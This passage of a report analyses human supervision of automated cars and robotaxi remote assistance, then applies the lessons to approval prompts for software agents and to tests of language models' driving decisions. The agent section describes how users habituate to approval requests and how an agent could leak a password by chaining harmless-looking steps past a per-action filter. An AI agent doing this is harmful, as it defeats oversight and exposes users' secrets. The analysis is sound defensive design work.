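When a person does the braking, the delay in the earlier stopping-distance formula becomes *T*, the time from when the problem becomes visible until the driver brakes. *T* includes noticing the problem, understanding it and moving a foot to the brake. At 100 km/h, with a deceleration of 6 m/s², braking alone takes 64 metres, and every second of *T* adds 28 metres.

Most measurements cover only the part of *T* that follows a request from the car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on such requests and defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious steering or braking. Regaining proper control takes longer than that first input. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* (2022), drivers took 3.12 seconds on average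 to press a takeover button and another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the car.

| Measurement | Time | Distance covered at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time, fastest study average | 0.69 s | 19 m |
| Takeover time, mean of the study averages | 2.72 s | 76 m |
| Pressing the button and regaining control | 7.01 s | 195 m |
| Takeover time, slowest study average | 19.79 s | 550 m |

Designers can't plan only for the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. Liang and colleagues note that takeover times are skewed, with a sizeable group of drivers who need much longer. Drivers also take longer to take over when they have more time, and they usually drive better afterwards. A short takeover time may therefore come from a driver who overreacted in an emergency.

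These figures are optimistic for a level 2 driver because they are measured from the takeover request, and a driver who gets no request has to notice the problem first. Even when a warning comes, it may come too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested two real cars in situations they could not handle. One issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. At 100 km/h, a car travels 16 and 13 metres in those times.

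### The ironies of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation. One is that designers automate a task because people make mistakes at it, then leave people to supervise the automation, where they make mistakes too (summarised in Cabrall, Eriksson and de Winter, 2018, *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation*). As the machine becomes more reliable, its supervisor has less reason to pay attention and gets less practice at doing the task by hand.

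Researchers already knew that watching for rare events is difficult. In 1948 Norman Mackworth published experiments on a task that resembled a wartime radar operator's watch for enemy aircraft. Participants detected fewer signals the longer they watched, even though they had clear instructions and wanted to do well.

Koopman, in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, applies the argument to stop signs. A driver whose car stops at only half of them will be ready to brake at every one, but hardly any drivers will be ready when a car that has stopped at 999 in a row drives through the thousandth.

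An improved car can be more dangerous if its driver pays less attention. In a hypothetical example, one car fails at 1 stop sign in 100 and its wary driver catches 99% of the failures, so it runs 1 sign in 10,000. A better car fails at only 1 sign in 1,000, but its relaxed driver catches half of the failures, so it runs 1 sign in 2,000, five times as many as the first car. If the relaxed driver still caught 95% of the failures, the better car would run only 1 sign in 20,000. Whether more reliable automation is safer under supervision therefore depends on how much drivers' attention declines as reliability improves, which only experiments can show.

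Steering may also matter in itself. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) explains that a driver's gaze normally guides the hands, and that automatic steering breaks this link. It describes an earlier experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which people looked further ahead when the car steered itself, but drove less steadily after taking over to avoid an obstacle.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and still hit it

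*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiments on supervised driving, three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. In two of them, 76 people supervised a car for 30 minutes while it followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h without making a mistake. The participants believed the car was automated, but a person in the back seat was driving it. The vehicle in front then suddenly changed lanes and revealed a garbage bag or a stationary inflatable car. The participants' car did not brake or warn them.

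Of the 76 drivers, 21 crashed, all while looking at the obstacle. They had been told beforehand that the system had limits, such as objects in the lane, and that they had to intervene. Sixty of the 76 had received detailed classroom training. Reminders during the drive had kept drivers' eyes on the road.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, studied video of the same 76 drivers. The obstacle came fully into view about 60 metres ahead, roughly three seconds away at 70 km/h. Braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 32 metres to stop from that speed, which left drivers about 1.5 seconds to start braking, or somewhat longer if they steered around the obstacle instead. A driver who waited even briefly to see what the car would do had used up most of that time.

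Many of those who crashed appear to have done just that. In a follow-up that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, 95% of them said they had expected the car to act. They had noticed the obstacle but hadn't understood that they needed to act themselves, so the second of the five conditions had failed.

The researchers had told 30 of the drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and given the other 46 no such rule. The rule made no difference to how people responded. Some drivers without the rule hit the obstacle without ever touching the wheel, but those already holding it did not react sooner.

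All the drivers who crashed reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the obstacle, and high-trust drivers generally responded later. However, drivers rated their trust after the event. Someone who has just driven into a balloon car has a reason to say "I thought it would stop", so the high ratings may partly be justifications made in hindsight. People may also trust a car more on a test track with researchers on board than on a motorway.

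### The Uber crash and later investigations

In 2018 an Uber test vehicle that was driving itself killed a pedestrian crossing a street in the Phoenix area. According to *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* (2023), a backup driver was in the driver's seat but watching TV on her phone.

Uber could have said truthfully that a person was supervising the car. This was a procedural promise of the kind described earlier. It covered only the operator's presence at the controls, which was no use while she was looking at her phone.

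When people attribute a crash to an inattentive supervisor, Koopman would also ask whether the car detected the inattention and whether it then acted to reduce the risk, such as by slowing down. If the answer to either question is no, he considers the design partly at fault. The supervisor may still deserve blame, but blaming her doesn't make the next supervisor more attentive.

American investigators have found similar problems in cars sold to the public. Pipkorn and colleagues cite National Transportation Safety Board reports, published between 2017 and 2019, on three crashes in which drivers had kept their hands off the wheel for long periods. Investigators of level 2 crashes have also named overreliance on the automation as a contributing cause, and have asked whether manufacturers should have foreseen the misuse.

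Koopman points out that many US state laws on autonomous vehicles cover only levels 3 to 5, so a company can avoid them by declaring that a human supervisor is responsible for safety. He calls this the "Level 2 loophole". The declaration also shifts blame to the driver. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022) argues that culpability should take account of what drivers can actually do, because they lose the awareness they need to respond when they supervise for long periods, and may not have time to regain it.

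### What Tesla drivers report

Tesla's instructions make the driver responsible at all times. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) examines how this works in practice, using interviews with people who drove with Autopilot or with Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, a test version of more capable software that could also make turns on city streets. The analysis covers the 99 of 103 interviews that were held in English.

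To assess tracing, they looked at whether drivers knew the rules (stay alert, keep both hands on the wheel), were ready to take corrective action, and accepted responsibility. Drivers who discussed responsibility accepted it, and one expected to lose in court if they blamed Autopilot. Their behaviour at the wheel varied more. Thirty-nine described keeping both hands on the wheel, and 13 described using one hand. One driver rested both hands underneath the wheel on clear motorways and jiggled it whenever the car displayed a reminder.

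Many drivers said they were less alert and less ready to intervene with Autopilot than with FSD Beta. Asked about keeping hands on the wheel, one answered "Autopilot no, FSD beta yes". This fits Bainbridge's argument, because drivers trusted Autopilot more. But they mostly described using Autopilot on motorways, while FSD Beta also drove on city streets, where anyone would pay more attention. Tesla had also told FSD Beta users that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". The interviews can't separate the effect of reliability from the effects of the road and the warning.

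Suryana and colleagues conclude that neither system fully satisfies meaningful human control. They argue that tracing falls short because accepting responsibility doesn't keep drivers ready to act. Tracking was also uneven, as drivers mostly praised lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring but reported that emergency braking sometimes missed debris or responded to obstacles that weren't there. Such "phantom braking" can also leave a driver without authority. Suryana and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Paula and colleagues, which found that 78% of drivers were unable to override it.

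These findings all rest on what drivers said about themselves. The researchers recruited them mainly through online Tesla groups, whose members are probably more enthusiastic and better informed than the average owner. Because the interviews were recorded video calls, drivers may also have been reluctant to admit breaking the rules, so they may have paid less attention than they reported.

### Shared steering and all-or-nothing hand-over

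George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour directly in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. They put 24 people aged 23 to 36, from the student and research community in Delft, in a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset. The car drove at a fixed 50 km/h on a two-way road and repeatedly overtook slower traffic, and participants could control only the steering.

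They drove four runs with each of two kinds of automation. In shared steering, the person and the software both apply force to the wheel constantly, and the car follows the combined result. In the all-or-nothing version, the software gives up the wheel when the person pushes with more than a small force (0.2 newton metres), and gradually takes it back once the person has eased off for a second. In every run, the software failed to detect one motorcyclist and steered towards a collision without warning the driver.

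With shared steering, drivers reacted faster, used less peak force, left more time before a possible collision and rated their control higher than in the all-or-nothing version. But the researchers timed reactions differently in the two versions. In the all-or-nothing version, a reaction began when the driver's push took authority from the software. In shared steering, it began when the driver's force opposed the software's, which could happen when a driver was just holding the wheel still as the software turned it. This difference may explain part of the speed advantage. The time left before a collision is a fairer comparison because the researchers calculated it the same way for both versions, and it showed a smaller advantage (0.35 standard deviations, against 1.33 for reaction time).

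After each run, participants rated how far they agreed with statements about control and responsibility. George and colleagues had predicted 15 links between these ratings and what people did at the wheel:

| What drivers rated | Measures expected to match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| I had sufficient control | Reaction time, peak force, steering reversals, jerkiness, time to collision | No match as predicted. Slower reactions went with *higher* ratings |
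| The car understood me | Conflict between the two steering forces, number of takeovers | Less conflict went with higher ratings |
| I understood the car | Conflict, steering reversals | No match |
| We worked together | Conflict, peak force, steering reversals, takeovers | No match |
| I felt responsible | Takeovers, deviation from the software's path | No match |

Only one of the 15 predictions held. That result (*p* = 0.001) would remain significant after a strict correction for 15 tests, which requires a *p*-value below about 0.003. The surprising result for reaction time (*p* = 0.014) would not, so it could be chance. If it is real, it may be because, as George and colleagues suggest, people who react late have to make bigger corrections, which feel more like being in control.

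A driver's sense of control is poor evidence of actual control. The software in this experiment followed a fixed path and had no understanding of the driver, yet people felt understood when the wheel resisted them less. A manufacturer could raise these ratings by reducing that resistance, without making the car better at responding to the driver's reasons.

The experiment also can't show whether shared steering prevents complacency, although George and colleagues suggest that it may. Each run lasted under two minutes and contained a failure, and the researchers had told participants to expect mistakes. These drivers had good reason to stay alert, unlike those on the Swedish test track, who had seen 30 minutes of faultless driving. A test of complacency would give people half an hour of reliable shared steering before the first failure.

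### Comparing the remedies

**Attention monitoring** helps mainly with the first condition, noticing. Victor and colleagues' reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, but more than a quarter of the drivers still crashed. Since everyone in the two experiments received reminders when they looked away too much, the results don't show how many would have crashed without them. Monitoring may also help predict who is at risk. In a later analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, 70% of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour. A car that detected this pattern could switch off the automation for that driver long before an emergency.

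A driver-monitoring system has to act promptly on what it detects. In videos that Tesla owners posted in 2016 and 2017, which Cabrall and colleagues describe, the car began to slow down about 30 seconds after the first warning to hold the wheel. At 100 km/h, a car travels more than 800 metres in that time. Drivers can also fool the sensors, for instance by wearing sunglasses or holding a phone above the wheel so that they seem to be watching the road. These systems also produce false alarms. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (2024), one Tesla driver described being warned to hold the wheel while already holding it, and another said the automation had disengaged for the same reason.

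**Shared steering** helps with time and authority because it keeps the driver physically involved and makes the car easier to correct. The evidence is a small simulator experiment with young drivers. The test-track result on keeping hands on the wheel is a reason for caution, although holding a wheel that turns by itself is less demanding than helping to steer. Shared steering also gives drivers less relief from the work of driving, and that relief is much of what people buy automation for.

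**Limits on where the system may run** reduce how often anyone has to intervene. Koopman reports that many severe crashes happened after drivers left a system on outside the conditions it was designed for. He wants the car to enforce these limits itself, since a driver can hardly judge when a lane marking has become too faded for the camera or when haze has become fog. He offers no experiment to show how many crashes this would prevent, but the argument is strong because enforcement by the car doesn't depend on the driver's attention. However, the Tesla drivers said they paid least attention on the roads where the software works best, so the remaining failures would happen when supervisors are least prepared. Suryana and colleagues therefore suggest stricter reminders on motorways than in towns.

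The most radical remedy is to abolish the supervisor's role. Cabrall and colleagues quote a proposal by Banks and co-authors that a person should either drive, with the car automating steering or speed but not both, or have no part in driving. In the cyclist example, that would mean either a driver who is already steering and can see the cyclist look round, or a car that has to handle the encounter without human help. Fewer than about 5% of the studies in Cabrall and colleagues' survey recommended avoiding the supervisor's role, while around 70% or more recommended supporting it with better information or design. These shares show what researchers have proposed, and their proposals may have been shaped more by the cars already on sale than by what works.

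## Calling on a person only when the machine asks

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to watch it, but its operator can keep people in a control room and have the car contact them when its software has low confidence in what to do. The industry calls this remote assistance. It lets one person serve many cars, and nobody has to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving. But it works only if the car can detect when it needs help, someone is free to answer, and the answer is right.

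### How a car asks for help

In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote assistance works. Senator Markey's office (2026) later argued in a report that a car with no safety driver needs much stricter safeguards than one with a human backup at the wheel. In their replies, Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, and the robotaxi companies May Mobility, Zoox and Waymo all say that the remote assistant advises the software, which does the driving.

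Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, gave the most detail. When one of its cars meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a pool of agents, and software assigns the request to someone certified for that type of question. The agent might say whether the car is clean enough for the next passenger or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car then uses or rejects the advice, and the agent returns to the pool. According to Waymo's letter to the senator, the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent answers.

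The car can veto a suggestion because it keeps checking its surroundings. In one example from the letter, an agent proposes a route, but the car waits to take it because a cyclist is about to enter the path.

A signal takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and the remote-assistance centres in the US, and 250 milliseconds for centres abroad. The whole exchange takes seconds, mostly because the agent has to look at the scene and reply, so remote assistance can't prevent an imminent collision. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, the agent's work began after the impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board reports that the agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

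The design also covers what the vehicle does while it waits for a person to answer. Aurora requires a lorry to stay safe even if nobody answers, for instance by pulling off the motorway. A robotaxi at a junction may have nowhere to pull over, and it blocks the road if it stops where it is.

A remote agent could permit the car behind the cyclist to cross the double line, as a traffic centre could. May Mobility's agents can already approve manoeuvres outside a car's pre-approved behaviour, although the company doesn't say whether these include crossing a double line. But a car that is following safely and lawfully won't send a request unless something like the Delft reason scores triggers one.

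### Seventy agents and 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about one agent for every 43 vehicles, though some vehicles will be parked or charging. About half the agents work in the United States and half in the Philippines. In its letter, Waymo withholds the frequency of requests and the official ratio of agents to vehicles as confidential business information, so calculating the workload requires assumptions.

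Suppose each request takes an agent 30 seconds. Seventy agents can then clear 140 requests a minute. If all 3,000 cars are on the road and each sends a request every five minutes, 600 requests arrive a minute, more than four times what the agents can handle.

If cars stop while they wait for help, the queue eventually levels off, because a waiting car doesn't send new requests. At that point, about 700 cars are driving and 2,300 are waiting or being helped. Each car drives for five minutes and then stands still for about 16. Waymo could avoid this backlog only if its cars requested help no more than once every 21 minutes on average, or if it had at least 300 agents.

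The agents' usual load is probably much lighter. Waymo's cars together drive over 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles each hour on average. If each request takes 30 seconds, the agents could answer one request for roughly every three miles driven.

They could also work quite close to their limit if the cars' requests were independent of one another. If requests arrived at random at 126 a minute, or 90% of capacity, the average wait would be little more than a second, according to a standard queueing formula called Erlang C. The wait is short because, in a pool of 70 people, somebody is nearly always about to become free.

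But the formula doesn't apply when many requests have the same cause. Cars running the same software tend to request help in the same situations, so if fog or a failed traffic light causes one car to request help, others nearby will probably do the same. An operator that staffs for average demand will then have too few agents. Staffing for the peak would leave most agents idle on a normal day.

### The San Francisco power cut

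A substation fire on 20 December 2025 cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a human agent before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion.

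Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. The first signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars handled them without notable trouble. At about 5 pm requests rose well above normal, response times lengthened, and some cars waited at dark junctions for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

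Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the remaining vehicles. Waymo says the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

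City officials described more serious effects. SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. (It also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this seems to confuse the number of stops with the number of cars.)

The simple load calculation doesn't fully explain the backlog. Even if all 7,000 crossings had required an agent, requests would have averaged only about 19 a minute between noon and the suspension of service, far below the assumed capacity of 140. So either the requests were heavily bunched, as Waymo says, or the agents could handle fewer than 140 a minute, or both. A confusing junction may take much longer than 30 seconds to assess, and only agents certified for a given type of request can answer it. The figure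 of 70 agents also dates from two months later and covers every city where Waymo operates.

Delays can also cause more delays. A car waiting for an answer blocks the cars behind it, and some of those may be robotaxis that now need help getting around it. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might have to free particular cars first. This is difficult if remote assistance treats every car as a separate case.

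Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The timeline partly supports him, because Waymo could have taken cars off the road during the nearly five hours between the first dark signals and the surge. Zoox says it monitors how busy its agents are and makes fewer robotaxis available when necessary, which limits the load even if nobody knows the cause.

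Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Its staff can also mark a whole region as having a power cut, so that cars there can proceed with fewer requests. This single decision replaces thousands of separate answers, but it means people check each crossing less, and a mistake in marking the region would affect every car there.

### A wrong answer in Austin

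More agents would have shortened the queue in San Francisco, but they couldn't have ensured that each answer was correct. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on a Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026 with nobody on board the car. The bus was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended, so the law required traffic to stop.

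The car stopped and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and there was no crash. The NTSB released these findings in March 2026, before it had determined the probable cause.

The base controller had acted correctly here until the person's answer led it to make a mistake. The car could reject advice, but that didn't prevent the mistake. This ability is most useful when an agent suggests a path, because the car can check the path for obstacles. When the car asks for a fact it couldn't establish itself, it has little to check the answer against.

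The findings don't explain why the agent answered "No". Waymo's letter shows that the company takes errors seriously. Agents must pass a certification test for each type of request, lose their certification immediately after a mistake, and recertify every six months. Waymo also measures correctness and handling time. Timing agents could encourage them to answer after a quick glance, but there is no evidence that this happened in Austin.

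Even very good agents will make mistakes at this scale. If each of 3,000 cars received one answer a day and the agents were right 99.9% of the time, about three cars a day would get a wrong answer. A second agent could check each answer, but this would double the work, and both agents might misread the same unclear image.

It would be cheaper to require a second opinion only for answers that could cause harm. If an agent wrongly says that a bus has active signals, the car waits a little longer, but if the agent misses active signals, the car may drive past children crossing the road. Waymo could therefore act on one agent's "yes" but check a "no" with a second agent, or have the car stay put for as long as its own cameras detect something that looks like a stop arm.

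### Cars that never ask

Many of the other school-bus incidents suggest a different failure, in which the car misjudges a situation without any human input. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, cited 19 documented cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses in Austin. According to a letter from NHTSA, it opened its investigation after a Waymo car came out of a side street and passed in front of a bus with its lights flashing and its stop arm out.

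Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus could set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or withdrawn its stop arm. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports a further case in Austin on 25 March, after the update. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the fix was in place.

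Motorway construction zones caused similar trouble. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes six cars in Phoenix that failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove into construction zones. In the San Francisco area, seven more entered lanes with active construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a car may enter a construction zone because it wrongly prioritises avoiding other hazards or because it fails to recognise the zone.

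A car that doesn't recognise a construction zone won't request help with it, however many remote agents are free. The remedy for that recall included more remote assistance capability, which can help only if something triggers a request. KnowNo calibrates how uncertain a robot must be before it requests help, but doing the same for cars doesn't help with a type of situation that was missing from the calibration examples.

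Waymo's cars were back on motorways by July 2026, and the incidents continued. On 5 November, three of them entered a closed construction area near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's motorways from 11 November. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) quotes the department as calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that the company also stopped driverless motorway trips in its other markets.

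On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a car-news item that summarises the filings, each covers 4,488 vehicles:

| | Closed motorway lanes | Officers directing traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Cars may enter a closed lane and keep driving in it | A car may stop obeying an officer it can no longer see |
| Incidents described | Eight from 1 October to 6 November, three more on 9 November | A crash on 8 May |
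| Remedy | Still in development, so no motorway trips for now | Software update, completed in November |

Waymo said the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, 2026).

Neither the department's statement nor these accounts of the recalls mention a remote agent, so there is no evidence that bad advice contributed. They also do not show whether any of the cars asked for help. The crash in May shows how a car's confidence can rise for the wrong reason. An officer signalled the car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit another vehicle.

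Designers can reduce this problem by not relying only on the car's own uncertainty estimate to decide when to ask a person. A separate monitor could apply a written rule, such as "after an officer's order to stop, stay stopped until an officer or a remote agent says otherwise". A shield can enforce rules of this form. The monitor could also require confirmation whenever the cameras detect cones across a lane, even when the planner's uncertainty estimate is low. But such rules still depend on detecting the officer or the cones, and each adds requests to the queue.

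### Software agents that ask permission

Designers of software agents face the same choice about when the agent should ask for approval. A coding agent built on a language model, for example, can edit files, run commands and send data over the internet. If it must get approval for every action, it doesn't have to recognise risks itself, but the check then depends on the user reading the requests.

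Users who see hundreds of harmless requests learn that the answer is nearly always yes, and may start approving without reading. This habituation resembles what happens to drivers who supervise a reliable self-driving car. If 20 out of 10,000 proposed actions are harmful, a user who judges every one correctly approves 99.8% of them, while a user who approves everything without reading approves 100%. A high approval rate can therefore mean either that most requests are harmless or that users have stopped checking. To tell which, a developer would need to know how often users refuse the harmful requests.

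Asking only about risky actions can catch more harm even if the filter that selects them is imperfect. In this invented example, the filter picks out 200 of the 10,000 actions, including 18 of the 20 harmful ones, and anyone who reads a request judges it correctly:

| | Ask about everything | Ask only about risky actions |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10,000 | 200 |
| Harmful actions among them | 20 | 18 |
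| Share of requests the user reads | 10% | 80% |
| Harmful actions stopped, on average | 2 | 14.4 |

The selective filter lets two harmful actions through without asking the user, but it stops seven times as many as asking about everything does. It stops more only because the user reads a larger share of its requests. If the user read 80% of the requests under the selective filter, asking about everything would stop more harmful actions only if the user read more than 72% of all 10,000 requests.

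A useful test for when a system should ask a person is whether the action can be undone. If an agent edits a file and the system keeps the old version, the user can review the change later and restore the file. The user can't take back an email, a payment or a published password, so the agent has to get approval first. A car that turns into the wrong street can usually turn back, but if it drives past a bus as a child steps out, the harm may be permanent.

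A filter that judges actions one at a time can miss harm that comes from combining them, though. For example, an agent could read a file that contains a password, then open a web page with the password in its address, which would send the password to whoever runs the site. Reading the file changes nothing, and opening a web page usually looks harmless. The filter therefore has to track what information the agent has already seen, as well as what it does next. People have the same problem when they are asked to approve small steps without being shown where they lead.

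As with cars, the filter should be separate from the agent, because an agent that misinterprets a command may not flag it for review. A fixed rule that a person must approve every permanent deletion works regardless of the agent's confidence level, provided the software can recognise every command that deletes something.

The wording of the request also matters, because "Allow this command?" invites a quick yes, while "Permanently delete 340 files, including 12 with no backup?" shows the user what is at stake. An option to "always allow" a type of command reduces the number of requests, but the user gives that permission after seeing one harmless case, and it also covers later harmful ones.

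Unlike a car at a junction, a software agent can usually wait for hours without holding anyone up. But a person who runs many agents can fall behind on their requests. If ten agents each ask every two minutes, the user gets five requests a minute, and at 15 seconds each, reading them properly takes 75 seconds. The user has to let the agents wait, run fewer of them, or approve some requests without reading them. Approving without reading takes the least effort.

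## Testing the layer and arguing that it adds safety

A layer built on human reasons should make the car respond to those reasons and leave people better off, but it can do the first without the second. The Delft supervisor got a simulated car to overtake the cyclist. That was a single run, which can't show how often such overtaking would cause harm.

### Changing the reasons to see whether the decision changes

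The most direct test of tracking is to change the reasons, keep everything else the same, and see whether the decision changes.

*CARE Drive* applied this test to GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. Each model received a picture of the road from the driver's seat and a written description of the scene. The cyclist was 10 metres ahead, riding at about 13 km/h, and the car had been following for 24 seconds. The model chose between staying behind and overtaking across the double line. In some runs the prompt also contained a policy based on the thirteen categories of reasons from the Delft interviews. Under this policy, the model was to put avoiding physical harm first and weigh the other reasons against one another. The table shows how many times out of 30 each model overtook on an empty road.

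| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | Mini | Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Reasons, and think step by step | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Reasons, and compare both options in turn | 30 | 25 | 11 |

Without the reasons, every model obeyed the line every time, even when the prompt asked for step-by-step thinking, so the added text did change the decision. But the researchers always added all thirteen reasons together, so the test can't show which of them mattered. A model that just treated the list as permission to break the law would produce much the same results. Removing one reason at a time, or replacing the list with an equally long text about something else, would help separate these explanations.

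The 30 out of 30 result is also less reliable than it looks. The paper's method section says the models' explanations could be any length in this test, but its results section says they were limited to a few sentences. A follow-up on the same scene suggests that the results section is right. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4.1 overtook in 29 of 30 runs when it had to be brief, but in only 15 of 30 when there was no length limit.

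### A verdict for an empty road

The follow-up added two other scenes. In one, a car was approaching in the opposite lane and would be 8.5 seconds from a collision at the moment the automated car was passing the cyclist. In the other, the opposite lane was empty but a vehicle was waiting behind. These are the results for GPT-4.1 with the prompt that compares both options, again out of 30:

| Scene | Overtook, any length of explanation | Overtook, a few sentences only |
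|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 23 | 29 |
| Oncoming car | 28 | 0 |
| Vehicle behind | 12 | 1 |

With no limit on length, the model overtook at least as often when a car was coming as when the road was empty. The researchers counted the 28 as a success, writing that the model "remains strongly aligned with expert judgment". That was partly why they chose this prompt for their main experiment.

But the experts had judged a scene with an empty opposite lane. In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), an account of the Delft interviews, one expert found overtaking acceptable if the opposite lane was empty, and another expected a driver to overtake only if it put nobody at risk. Their judgment doesn't apply to a road with an oncoming car. Overtaking might still be defensible there, since 8.5 seconds is a generous margin. In a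 study the researchers cite, drivers passing cyclists in oncoming traffic left 3.3 seconds on average. The researchers would have to show experts the scene with the oncoming car to find out whether they consider overtaking acceptable.

Even for the empty road, the evidence that experts recommend overtaking is weaker than *CARE Drive* suggests. The paper refers to a clear majority who recommend it, but the interview account identifies only six of the 18 experts as saying that the car should overtake, because the questions had asked for predictions rather than recommendations.

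### What moved the decision and what did not

In the main experiment, the researchers kept the oncoming car and varied five factors: the time to collision, whether a vehicle was behind, whether the passenger was in a hurry, how long the car had been following, and whether the model had to be brief. They ran each of the 120 combinations 30 times and estimated how much each factor changed the odds of overtaking, meaning the chance of overtaking divided by the chance of staying behind.

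| Change | Odds of overtaking multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Time to collision rises from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds | 20.4 |
| A vehicle is behind | 3.8 |
| Following time rises from 12 to 24 seconds | 0.95 (could be chance) |
| The passenger is in a hurry | 0.42 |
| The model must explain itself in a few sentences | 0.015 |

The model responded sensibly to the time to collision, the factor that matters most for safety. But the limit on explanation length divided the odds by about 66, a larger effect than that of any fact about the traffic. Nobody on the road has a reason to care how long the explanation is, so a system that tracks reasons should make the same choice regardless of the limit.

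The two reasons at the centre of the cyclist case fared worst. A hurried passenger made overtaking *less* likely, and a longer wait behind the cyclist had no significant effect. The second result is partly due to the study's design, because even the shortest wait, 12 seconds, exceeded the 10 seconds after which the researchers assumed that cyclists become uncomfortable. Including a three-second wait would have made the test fairer. The average may also hide a mixed pattern, since overtaking generally became more common with a larger time margin after a short wait, but levelled off or declined after a long one.

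Speed is another problem. With no limit on length, the model took an average of 19.6 seconds to decide in the scene with the oncoming car, which would probably have passed by then. Brief answers took 5.6 seconds, so the researchers used them for a demonstration in the CARLA simulator. The simulated car overtook when the road was empty and stayed behind when another car was coming. This result is reassuring, but in the main experiment the model hardly ever overtook when it gave brief answers, whatever else changed.

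### Tests of newer models

The researchers tested GPT-4.1, which was already dated, and they say access and cost kept them from using newer models such as GPT-5.2. More recent studies of driving models address related questions, but none of those described here repeats the test.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write a short justification and then compute a path for the car. The researchers changed the justification, for instance from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and had the model compute a new path from it. Because a model might react to any change of wording, they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase. They also compared the result with how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras, and checked whether each original path went to the side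 the model had announced. The table covers the three models they tested on the same set of real drives, with percentages calculated from their published averages.

| Model | Path went the announced way | Effect of changing the stated decision | Effect of deleting the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 | 10% of the camera effect | 26% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 15% | 7% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 | 19% | under 1% |

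AutoVLA nearly always drove where it said it would, but changing the words of its explanation had little effect on its path, and deleting them had a larger effect. The explanation and the path may agree because both depend on the same camera images and driving instructions, not because the car acts on the stated reason. An inspector who compared the two would nearly always find a match, but could not tell from this whether the explanation influenced the driving.

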